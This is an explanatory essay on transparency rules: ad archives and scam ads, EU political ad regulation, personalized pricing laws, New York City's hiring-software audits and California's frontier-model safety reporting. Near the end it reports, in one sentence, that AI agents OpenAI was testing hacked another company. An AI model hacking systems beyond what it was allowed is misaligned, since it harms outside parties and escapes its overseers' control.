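Meta opened its Ad Library in 2018, after Russian advertisers had posed as Americans during the 2016 election. Political advertisers must prove who they are and where they live, and the library shows who paid, how much they spent and whom they targeted. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms and search engines to archive all their ads. Researchers must be able to search these archives by several criteria at once and download data automatically. The archives also record how platforms moderated the ads, which *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) describes as an improvement on earlier archives.

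Such archives let outsiders measure a whole campaign. EDMO BELUX, a research group that studies disinformation, used them to count 30,000 political ads worth €8.7 million in 15 countries before the 2024 European elections, though cleaning the data took a lot of effort. Regulators also use the archives to find fraud. Japanese officials searched Meta's library for fake investment offers and AI-made celebrity endorsements, and treated the results as a test of how well Meta fought scams.

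Meta responded by deleting the scam ads that regulators were most likely to find. Reuters' *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) describes internal documents in which staff identified the words and celebrity names that Japanese users searched most. Staff then ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads they found. Their stated aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists", and Meta later used the tactic in other countries. The company replied that it also deleted the ads from its platforms, and that fewer scams in the library means fewer on the platform. The deletions did some good, but once a company cleans up the searches that officials run, officials can no longer use those searches to judge how common scams are.

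Taiwan went further and required platforms to verify every advertiser's identity, which is in effect a licensing rule. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in markets that required it. Taiwan's government reports that investment scam ads fell by 96% over a year, though it also introduced an AI scanner and a public reporting system. Some of the harm moved to other countries, because Meta's system showed the blocked ads to users there. The EU may follow Taiwan. On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads with billions of views, and it suggested advertiser verification as one remedy (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

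Other platforms' archives were missing basic information. After the Commission objected, TikTok promised to show each ad in full, with its web links, and to update its archive faster. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches. One concerned its ad archive, which *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes as insufficiently transparent and unreliably accessible. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for repairs and allowed six months to carry it out, although a board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient. By then, the archive duty had applied to X for almost three years.

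### How a transparency law ended political ads

Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising has applied across the EU since October 10, 2025. Political ads must carry a label that states who paid, what the ad cost, which election or issue it concerns and whether the advertiser targeted an audience. Sellers must keep records, and online ads must go into a public archive. Advertisers may use personal data to target political ads online only if people provided the data themselves and explicitly agreed to that use, and may not profile people by sensitive traits such as religion.

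None of this bans political ads, but the two largest sellers stopped selling them in the EU. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and stopped on September 22, 2025. Meta stopped on October 6. It blamed "an untenable level of complexity and legal uncertainty" in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025).

Platforms earned little from political ads compared with the fines they risked. The regulation allows fines of up to 6% of annual worldwide turnover, which for Meta would be almost $10 billion. A 1% chance of a fine at a tenth of that maximum would cost Meta about $10 million on average. That is roughly what EDMO BELUX found parties in 15 countries had spent on Google and Meta together before the European elections. Meta's total income from political and social issue ads was larger, but still too small for investors to notice its loss. When a product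 earns so little, even moderate disclosure costs can have the effect of a ban.

The targeting limits probably mattered more than the disclosure duties, at least to Meta. The company had labeled and archived political ads for seven years and still does so outside the EU, and the only specific example in its complaint concerns targeting. *How (and why) to fix political ads in the EU*, by Who Targets Me, a group that campaigns for transparent political ads, also blames the targeting limits. Disclosure would still have added costs, since EDMO BELUX found that neither company's existing archive fully met the new requirements. But both companies might well have stayed in the market if the law had required only labels and archives.

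Their withdrawal did not end paid political messages. In Hungary, which held an election in April 2026, three Facebook pages that looked like lifestyle or local news outlets ran 1,257 ads promoting the justice minister, and Meta classified only 45 of them as political. Another page, with a few hundred followers, paid to show AI-generated videos about war to hundreds of thousands of people. Meta had removed 15 of that page's 129 ads by mid-February, reportedly for violent images. Both cases come from *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a brief by the civil liberties group Liberties.

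The regulation was supposed to give the public more information about political ads, but in Hungary the public got less. Unlike the old ads, these come without spending or targeting data, because Meta publishes that data only for ads it has classified as political. Google closed its archive of past political ads, and when it stops an offending ad, it also deletes the ad from its general archive, so Hungarian researchers have to find such an ad while it is running.

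In Hungary, the party willing to keep advertising gained the most. Between January 1 and February 11, 2026, the researchers tracked 407 pages of politicians and organizations linked to three parties. Pages linked to Fidesz, the governing party at the time, ran 456 of the 457 ads they found, while the main opposition party, Tisza, ran none. Hungary had not appointed an authority to enforce the regulation, so a party that ignored it faced little risk of penalties at home.

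In Germany, the withdrawal took a tool away from mainstream parties. Political advertisers spent about €14 million in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of that, or about €385,000, while the Greens spent about ten times as much and the two largest mainstream parties about five times as much each. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* argues that the loss of ads probably helped shape the later state election in Saxony-Anhalt. However, the spending figures don't measure how many votes the ads had been winning, and the AfD's reach through influencers and unpaid posts had already grown before the ads stopped.

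Charities and campaign groups also lost the ability to advertise on social issues through Meta, because its ban covers those ads. The European Partnership for Democracy warns that the regulation may become largely symbolic if no major company sells political ads. The EU could try to bring the companies back by moving the targeting limits into a separate law, though Who Targets Me doubts they would return. An easier fix would be to require platforms to archive the political ads they reject or remove, as Liberties recommends.

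### Bans on targeting children and using sensitive data

The DSA also contains two targeting bans, which did not drive platforms away. Platforms may not show ads based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. They also may not target anyone by profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. Under both rules, a platform can still sell the same ad space another way, such as by matching an ad to the video beside it.

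Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, tested the ban on profiling minors on TikTok. In December 2025 they ran six automated accounts in Germany, three registered as 16 or 17 years old and three as 20 or 21. They paired each minor account with an adult account and assigned each pair an interest (beauty, fitness or gaming), which both accounts signalled by watching and liking matching videos. An AI model, which agreed with human checkers about 90% of the time, sorted the videos shown to the accounts into ads that TikTok had sold, promotions by influencers and brands that hadn't paid TikTok, and ordinary videos.

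| | Minors | Adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Videos seen | 2,395 | 4,700 |
| Ads sold by TikTok | 28 (1.2%) | 515 (11.0%) |
| Of these, matched the account's interest | 14% | 21% |
| Promotions by influencers and brands | 237 (9.9%) | 566 (12.0%) |
| Of these, matched the account's interest | 92% | 80% |

TikTok appears to have obeyed the ban. It sold few ads aimed at the minors' accounts, and those ads did not consistently match the accounts' interests. But the ban covers only ads that a platform is paid to show, and those made up 28 of the 265 commercial videos the minors saw. The other 237 were influencer and brand promotions, and creators had labeled only 14 of them. The DSA requires TikTok only to give creators a labeling tool here, which it does.

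Solarova and colleagues conclude that profiling of minors continues through influencer promotions, and they want the law to cover those promotions. Their data support a weaker claim, because an account that has liked 25 makeup videos will get more makeup videos, some of them promotions, even if no advertiser chose to reach a sixteen-year-old. Influencer promotions also made up a slightly smaller share of the minors' feeds than of the adults' feeds, so the audit gives no sign that advertisers switched to influencers to get around the ban. But it had only three accounts per age group, so it couldn't rule that out.

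The missing labels are easier to fix. If a small research team's model can detect unlabeled promotions with about 90% accuracy, TikTok can probably do better and add the labels itself. That would at least put the promotions into its public archive, which currently includes only the ones creators disclose. The labels might not help the children much, since research that Solarova and colleagues cite finds that young people attached to an influencer often recognize an ad without becoming more critical of it.

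Compliance with the ban on using sensitive data is harder to test. Researchers can register an account with a false birth date, but they can't see whether a platform inferred an illness from someone's searches and used it to choose an ad. The DSA requires platforms to show the main targeting criteria with every ad, which exposes an advertiser who picks a sensitive category. In June 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by the LinkedIn groups they had joined, after campaigners complained that membership could reveal sensitive traits. An inference made by the platform's software would not appear among the published criteria, so a regulator would have to inspect the software to find it.

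## Prices set from personal data

An online shop can use a customer's past purchases, location or browsing history to estimate how much that customer would pay, and then set the price accordingly. Companies call this personalized pricing, and critics call it surveillance pricing. Disclosure seems well suited to this practice, because the person who might be overcharged reads the notice while deciding whether to buy, and can often switch easily to another shop. New York State began requiring such a notice in November 2025, but by June 2026 its legislature had voted to replace the requirement with a ban on the practice.

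### Who pays more and who pays less

Suppose a kettle costs a shop $6 and three people want one. If the shop charges everyone the same, it does best at $14, where it sells two kettles and makes a $16 profit. If software estimates what each person would pay, the shop can charge slightly less than each estimate and sell to all three.

| Buyer | Would pay at most | Single price | Personalized price | Result |
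| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | $20 | $14 | $18 | Pays $4 more |
| Ben | $14 | $14 | $13 | Pays $1 less |
| Cara | $8 | Doesn't buy | $7 | Can now buy |

The shop now makes $20. Two of the three buyers are better off, but buyers as a group do worse. If a buyer's gain is the most they would pay minus the price, the buyers' total gain falls from $6 to $4.

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), the economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra found the same pattern. Using a pricing experiment at a recruitment website, they estimated that personalized prices would benefit over 60% of customers but reduce customers' total gain. Those customers were businesses paying to advertise jobs, so the proportions could be quite different for groceries.

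People will pay more when they are desperate, but defenders of personalized pricing often assume that those who will pay more are rich and those who won't are poor. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill* (2026) lists examples from a draft policy by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In one, a rideshare company charges more for a trip to a medical facility because data suggests an emergency. In another, a delivery company charges more to people who probably can't leave home. These customers may well be poor, and they are the least able to shop around.

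Nobody outside the companies knows how common it is to set prices from personal data. Many people suspect grocers, airlines and rideshare companies of it, but public evidence is limited (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). In October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data in pricing.

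### The sentence New York requires

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on November 10, 2025. A business that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display this sentence near the price: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". *Section 349-A* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines personal data as anything that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device.

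The act exempts insurers and many financial institutions. It also exempts prices lower than the one in a customer's existing subscription contract. Taxi and rideshare companies may use location data without a notice if they use it only to calculate a fare from the trip's distance and duration.

The penalty is at most $1,000 per violation, and the attorney general must first send a letter giving the company time to comply. A company that hides its use of personal data therefore risks little until someone catches it, which is hard because each shopper normally sees only one price.

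The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued before the law took effect. It argued in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) that retailers use algorithms to save customers money and that the required sentence was "misleading and ominous". Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in Manhattan, dismissed the case in October 2025, applying the lenient test for required factual statements (ruling excerpted in Reason, 2025). He found the notice reasonably related to the state's interest in helping consumers understand how sellers set prices (Dabo, 2025, *Court rejects retailers' bid to block New York surveillance pricing law*).

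The retailers appealed. In February 2026 the New York Attorney General (2026) told the appeals court that the disclosure sentence is both factual and uncontroversial. It is certainly factual, but the retailers have a point that a true sentence can still mislead if it makes a discount look like a trick.

### What the notice leaves out

In the kettle example, Ana, Ben and Cara would all see the same sentence. It would not show Ana that she is paying $4 more than she would under a single price, or Cara that she is getting a bargain. If all three went elsewhere, Ana might save money, but Cara would probably end up without a kettle. The notice would then remove some benefit along with some harm, because buyers could not tell from it which group they were in.

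Ordinary promotions require the same warning. Data Protection Report's *New York's algorithmic pricing law* (2025) gives the example of a restaurant that texts a passer-by an offer of 10% off soup and a sandwich. The coupon would have to carry the warning because the restaurant used the person's phone number and location.

Food delivery customers may already have seen the notice in their apps, according to Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price*. Uber also began showing it to New York customers in November 2025, but insisted that its prices depend only on geography and demand. If that is true, many riders would already expect the use of data that the notice disclosed. If the same notice appears on discounts, ordinary fares and overcharges, shoppers have good reason to ignore it.

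Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that shoppers respond weakly to disclosure. In 2021 the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published a laboratory experiment in which disclosures about personalized prices had little effect on what shoppers in Ireland and Chile bought. Laboratory shoppers have less at stake than people spending their own money on a weekly shop, but they also have fewer distractions.

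ConsumerAffairs' *Algorithmic pricing law takes effect in New York* advises shoppers to check the price on another device or account, or to ask a friend to look. That would tell Ana what she needs to know, but few people will do it for a carton of milk. A more useful notice would show her both prices: "Your price is $18. Our price without your data is $14."

The FTC's draft policy, published in August 2026, calls for more than New York's sentence but does not call for that comparison. A business should disclose that a price is personalized, on what basis, and from what types of data when consumers reasonably expect prices not to depend on their data. Calling a price "exclusive" would probably mislead people, while explaining that the company estimated it from purchases on the same account might be enough. The draft does not settle whether some personalized prices are unfair even when the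 company fully discloses them.

### How Instacart's price tests ended

An investigation, rather than a notice, led to the clearest example of a company changing its conduct. In December 2025, the economic policy group Groundwork Collaborative and the consumer organization Consumer Reports published tests of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Volunteers had added the same products from the same store to their online carts at the same time. About three-quarters of the products had more than one price, and some shoppers saw prices up to 23% higher than others did.

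Instacart stopped the tests about two weeks later. New York's notice requirement had been in force for six weeks by then, but it probably had little to do with the decision. Instacart said that it varied prices at random and did not use personal data, in which case the law didn't require a notice. The investigation gave journalists a large, simple number and a named company to report. Reuters had also reported that the FTC was investigating Instacart's pricing, so fear of a regulator may have mattered as much as embarrassment.

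This suggests that the public and regulators are a better audience for price disclosures than individual shoppers. A law could require large sellers to record the prices they offered for each product and let researchers search those records, much as European law requires platforms to archive advertisements. The volunteers had to create a small version of such a record themselves. With a full record, an analyst could see whether people in poorer neighborhoods pay more, which a single shopper could not learn from a label.

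A searchable record would also cover random price tests, which New York's proposed ban may miss. The ban applies to algorithms that use personal data to charge people different prices, and a company that assigns prices at random could argue that it uses no personal data.

### How the bans define the practice

Legislators proposed bans before they could learn much from the notice requirement. New York's bill to replace the requirement with a ban dates from December 17, 2025, five weeks after the requirement took effect. In 2026, U.S. state legislatures considered more than 40 bills on pricing that changes with data or conditions, according to DLA Piper (2026). As proposed, bills in California and Illinois would have covered retailers generally, not only grocers.

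| Place | Who is covered | What is forbidden | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maryland | Food stores of at least 15,000 square feet and delivery services | Using personal data to set higher prices | From October 1, 2026 |
| New Jersey | Sellers of groceries and certain household goods | Using personal data to set or vary prices | From August 1, 2027 |
| New York State (passed, awaiting signature in mid-November) | Most businesses | Using personal data to charge customers different prices | 180 days after it becomes law |
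| New York City (passed, awaiting signature in mid-November) | Most businesses | Using personal data to charge customers different prices | One year after it becomes law |

Connecticut has a ban similar to Maryland's and also requires sellers to disclose personalized pricing, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *New York Legislature Passes Ban on Personalized Pricing* (2026). New York Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31, 2026, to act on her state's bill. Seattle adopted a ban in October.

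Maryland's wording is the narrowest, because a grocer breaks the law only if it uses personal data to set a higher price. A grocer can often avoid this by raising its ordinary price and then using the data to set discounts. If the kettle shop lists its kettles at $20 and gives Ana 10% off, Ben 35% off and Cara 65% off, they still pay $18, $13 and $7, but the shop can say that everyone received a discount.

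Maryland also exempts prices connected with loyalty programs, memberships and subscriptions, as Grocery Dive notes. Many regular shoppers belong to such programs, so the exemption may cover much of the pricing the law was meant to stop. Consumer Reports' *Statement on the signing of Maryland's Protection from Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) criticized the law for "too many industry-friendly loopholes" and weak enforcement.

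The New York State Assembly's bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) deals with the discount trick more carefully. It requires a discount to be a real reduction from a reference price, which is a price the seller openly and actively offered to the public for a substantial and recent period. For example, a seller can't list a kettle at $20 for one morning and then call $18 a discount. Even a real discount can't use personal data unless it fits one of several exceptions, and the seller must give it to everyone who meets the disclosed conditions.

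Those exceptions are fairly generous. A shop may reward members of a loyalty program or base a discount on what a customer has bought from it before, as long as it discloses this and doesn't combine the purchase history with other data. It may also offer discounts to groups such as veterans, teachers and older people if customers identify themselves, but it can't infer from someone's browsing that they are a teacher.

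Enforcement may matter as much as the definition. New York's bill raises the maximum penalty from $1,000 to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, but legislators removed a provision that would have let customers sue. New Jersey kept one, and Skadden (2026) notes that it allows class actions. This lets a lawyer bring one case for 100,000 shoppers who were each overcharged $2, which is too little for any of them to take to court alone.

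Bans on personalized pricing may also have an unusual legal advantage over disclosure. In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York's law against credit card surcharges regulated speech because it controlled how shops described their prices. The Court contrasted this with ordinary laws on what sellers may charge, which regulate conduct. A ban on charging Ana $18 looks more like an ordinary price law, so it might face an easier free-speech test than a required warning.

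### What a ban would cost

If a ban brings back the single price of $14, Ana saves $4, Ben pays $1 more and Cara goes without. Buyers gain $2 in total, and the shop loses $4. Smalley reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani of New York City said of companies that price from personal data that "you only stand to lose," which is true of Ana but not of Ben or Cara. A legislator who cares mainly about poorer buyers would need to know whether buyers like Ana are poorer than buyers like Cara before deciding whether to support a ban.

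Business groups warn that New Jersey's ban could endanger loyalty programs and discounts, according to the New Jersey Globe's *Sherrill signs law banning ‘surveillance pricing’ on groceries* (2026). The warning seems exaggerated for programs with published terms, which the law largely protects. It is more justified for discounts that depend on guessing who needs one. Under New York's bill, a grocer couldn't infer from someone's data that they are short of money and quietly charge them less. The grocer could probably offer a discount to customers who say they receive food benefits, but some people won't know about it or will be too embarrassed to ask.

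Competition weakens the arguments both for and against a ban. According to DLA Piper, critics object that nobody has observed the harm in highly competitive markets such as groceries. If Ana can easily find the kettle for $14 elsewhere, a shop that tries to charge her $18 loses the sale, and a ban would prevent little harm. But banning a rare practice also does little damage beyond the expense of compliance. The answers to the FTC's orders could show whether overcharging is common enough to matter, but most legislators voted without waiting for them.

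The case for a ban is strongest where the buyer can't go elsewhere. A New York City Council press release cited a whistleblower from a rideshare company who said its app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. A notice is nearly useless to someone who needs a ride home before the phone dies. Legislators could ban any seller from raising prices based on signs of illness, emergency or a dying battery, without first deciding which supermarket coupons count as real discounts. For ordinary shopping, they could require sellers to show the reference price beside the personalized one, then check whether customers like Ana start buying elsewhere.

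## Hiring software in New York City

Applicants who dislike an employer's hiring software may have to give up the job, while shoppers can usually avoid a personalized price by buying elsewhere. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use such software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and to publish the results. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial software. But employers largely decide whether the law applies to them, and few have published audit results.

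### The number employers must publish

The law covers software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or promotion, such as a program that reads résumés and picks people to interview. An employer may use the software only if it has been audited within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results and notified candidates, according to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Candidates must get the notice at least ten business days before the employer uses the software on them.

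The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. Suppose a résumé screener chooses interviewees from 80 men and 60 women:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 80 | 40 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Women | 60 | 18 | 30% | 0.60 |

The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 30% of women and the highest group's rate is 50%, the women's ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If the software scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations such as Hispanic women.

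Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The screener would have had to select 24 women to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows the employer to publish the 0.60 ratio and keep using the software. Other discrimination laws still apply.

Software can have a good ratio without picking good workers, since a program that chose people at random would have a ratio close to 1. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a reporter who answered an interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. An app that makes this kind of error could still treat men and women alike.

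*Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study which found that software can pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race and role. This could happen, for example, if the audit combines different jobs in one ratio. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for each of two jobs. The software selects 40 men and 20 women for the warehouse job, and 20 men and 40 women for the office job. Men and women are selected at the same rate overall, so the combined ratio is 1.0, but the ratio within each job is 0.5.

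### Why a missing report proved nothing

In the fall of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as job seekers might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. Wright and colleagues report that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

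The team couldn't show that any employer had broken the law, even though its findings look like evidence of mass lawbreaking. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose one employer picks interviewees purely by the screening software's score, while another uses the same software but gives the score 30% of the weight, experience 30% and a recruiter's opinion 40%. Only the first employer needs an audit, and applicants can't see the weights.

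An employer without a public report might also use no such software, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might email its notices to applicants, and the students didn't apply for jobs. Or it might have paid for an audit and hidden the result. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When the team contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its software wasn't covered.

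Later counts were higher but still small. Gerchick et al. (2025) searched for every public audit and had found 44 reports by early November 2024.

The audits employers publish are probably not typical. The reports in the Cornell study contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many hiring tools on the market, possibly most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

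Publishing a bad ratio is risky because a rejected applicant can use it as evidence in a discrimination suit. The city's fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuous violation. That is a large sum for a small company, but an employer has little reason to fear the fine if it expects nobody to check. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may be advising clients that breaking the city's law is safer.

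The federal government may be reducing that risk of publishing. American civil rights law lets workers challenge a hiring practice that disadvantages a group, even unintentionally, if it doesn't measure what the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces this protection, writes that the Trump administration is attacking it. If federal officials lose interest in such cases, employers will risk less by publishing a bad ratio, but fewer officials will act on it.

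### How the city enforced the law

Enforcement depends mainly on complaints, and rejected applicants cannot sue under Local Law 144 itself. In December 2025, after auditing the law's first two years, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

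The low number of complaints is also weak evidence of compliance. When the auditors called the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department because operators misrouted them. Even an applicant who knew about the law, suspected a violation and called 311 to report it might not have reached the department.

In June 2025 the department's commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, described an "education-first approach" to the City Council. She said the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Yet its staff seldom consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help them judge whether software fell under the law, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

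The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to fix how it routes complaints, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their software. The demonstrations are probably the most useful change, since an official who watches a recruiter at work can see how much the recruiter relies on the score.

Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in January 2026. He has more money and staff than his predecessor, and a new research and analytics division. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early cases over hidden fees, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies, but none over hiring software. An employment agency that had charged job seekers illegal fees faced more than $2.2 million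 in penalties, so the department can punish employers and recruiters when it chooses.

Hiring software has since become a higher priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that in the fall Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasized enforcing existing laws. By November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacted them. But better enforcement can't entirely fix a rule that employers can avoid by changing how much weight they give a score. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) doesn't change the rule's definition and orders only a study of how such software affects the city's own employees.

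### What applicants can do with a notice

An applicant who receives a notice can ask the employer for a different assessment. The employer can refuse unless another law requires an alternative, for example because of a disability, although lawyers sometimes describe the provision as a right to opt out. An applicant who is refused must accept the software or withdraw. Someone who badly needs work will usually accept it, and most other employers may use similar tools anyway.

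Even an applicant who can be choosy about jobs learns little from the published audit. The students found reports in website footers, career pages and drop-down menus, and none explained the results well enough to guide a decision. A woman who sees a ratio of 0.60 in an audit can't tell whether asking for a human reviewer would help her or make things worse, because no law requires the employer to publish the same ratio for its recruiters.

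The notice helps more when the applicant has a specific problem with the software. A deaf applicant who learns that an app will score a spoken interview can ask beforehand for a written one. For most other applicants, the best use of the notice is probably to keep a copy in case they later complain or sue.

This leaves producer response as the main way the law could work. Wright and colleagues think it is most likely to work by making employers measure what their software does and ask whether they need it. But an employer can avoid measuring anything by deciding that the law doesn't cover its software. Wright and colleagues recommend covering any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. They also recommend putting all the reports in one public archive, so researchers can see whether impact ratios improve. Anyone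 drafting audit requirements for other AI products, including requirements for developers of the most capable models, could use both ideas.

### Bans in the EU and Illinois

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job applicants as well as employees, so an employer may not use software that judges from a candidate's face or voice whether she is nervous or enthusiastic.

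The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work leaves employers less room to exempt themselves, because it applies however much weight they give the software's score. It also covers vendors, whereas New York City's law puts duties only on employers and employment agencies. The ban probably sacrifices little benefit. The Act's preamble cites serious doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. If software can't read enthusiasm reliably, rejecting applicants for low enthusiasm scores doesn't help the employer either.

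The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions or tone of voice, so a vendor can still legally analyze the transcript of an interview instead, though that may be equally unreliable. The AI Act classifies most other hiring software as high-risk, which will bring duties such as testing and human oversight. The EU has postponed those duties.

Since January 1, 2026, Illinois civil rights law has instead prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for such groups. Many American neighborhoods remain segregated, so software can often infer an applicant's race from an address even if race isn't in the data. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for these decisions, but in June 2026 the state postponed the rules on what the notice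 must contain.

New York City requires employers to measure bias in their hiring software but sets no limit on it. Illinois does set a limit, but applicants there may have trouble discovering a violation because employers don't have to measure bias. An employer may not know its own ratio either, and may prefer not to find out if a bad result could become evidence in court. Connecticut partly addresses this problem by giving employers a reason to test. From October 2027, courts and the state's civil rights commission may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. But Connecticut doesn't require an audit, and its legislators dropped a proposed requirement to explain the main reasons for a rejection.

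### Whether legal risk drives out fairer software

Critics of Illinois's rule against discrimination argue that employers are scrapping hiring software that chose better candidates than people did, because the rule is so vague that keeping the software is too risky. If the recruiters who replace the software are more biased, the rule increases discrimination.

There is some evidence that legal duties lead employers to drop hiring software. In a survey, one employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. This is only one reply, and it doesn't show whether the software was fairer than the recruiters. Nobody appears to have counted how many Illinois employers have given up their tools. DLA Piper and the Washington Legal Foundation both advise employers to list, test and document their tools, which suggests that many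 plan to keep them.

Whether software is fairer depends heavily on its design. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2020), the economists Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman compared two résumé-screening algorithms with the human screeners at a large American company. The first algorithm, which copied patterns from past hiring, found stronger candidates than the screeners but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. A second algorithm, which also gave a chance to applicants from less familiar backgrounds, improved both the quality and the diversity of the candidates selected. The critics' argument would hold for an employer that dropped the second algorithm, but dropping the first could have made selection fairer.

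The critics' claim therefore needs to be tested on the software employers use. Suppose a screener's impact ratio is 0.75 and the recruiters' ratio is 0.65. Dropping the screener would increase the gap between groups, and the change could go unnoticed because the employer would no longer need an audit. If the recruiters' ratio were 0.90, dropping the screener would reduce the gap. Wright and colleagues recommend requiring employers to report on the human alternative too. Employers could have recruiters screen a sample of applications without seeing the software's scores for them, then publish both impact ratios. They would also need to track how well the people they hired performed, because an impact ratio doesn't measure which method found better workers.

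## Safety reports on the most capable AI models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and laws define the term by training compute or the developer's size. Researchers, rival developers, investors and regulators have the expertise to read safety reports on these models, and some of them can act on what they learn, whereas job applicants can do little with an audit of hiring software. The main difficulty for these expert readers is that most of the evidence stays inside the company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked another company. California's law on reporting dangerous incidents had been in force for six months, but it did not require OpenAI to tell the state.

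### What developers must publish and report

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state legislators shifted from liability toward transparency after California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Senate Bill 53 took effect in California on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

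Each of these developers must publish a safety framework that sets out how it tests its models and what it does when a test shows danger. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased models and responds to incidents. Before releasing a model, the developer must also publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses, restrictions and catastrophic risks. Companies usually put this information in a system card, a report published with the model that also covers its tests and safeguards.

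The required disclosures concern catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those of "serious injury to more than 50 people" or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic. A developer can comply without publishing anything about flattery, biased hiring advice or what its chatbot tells a suicidal teenager.

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The reports aren't public. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

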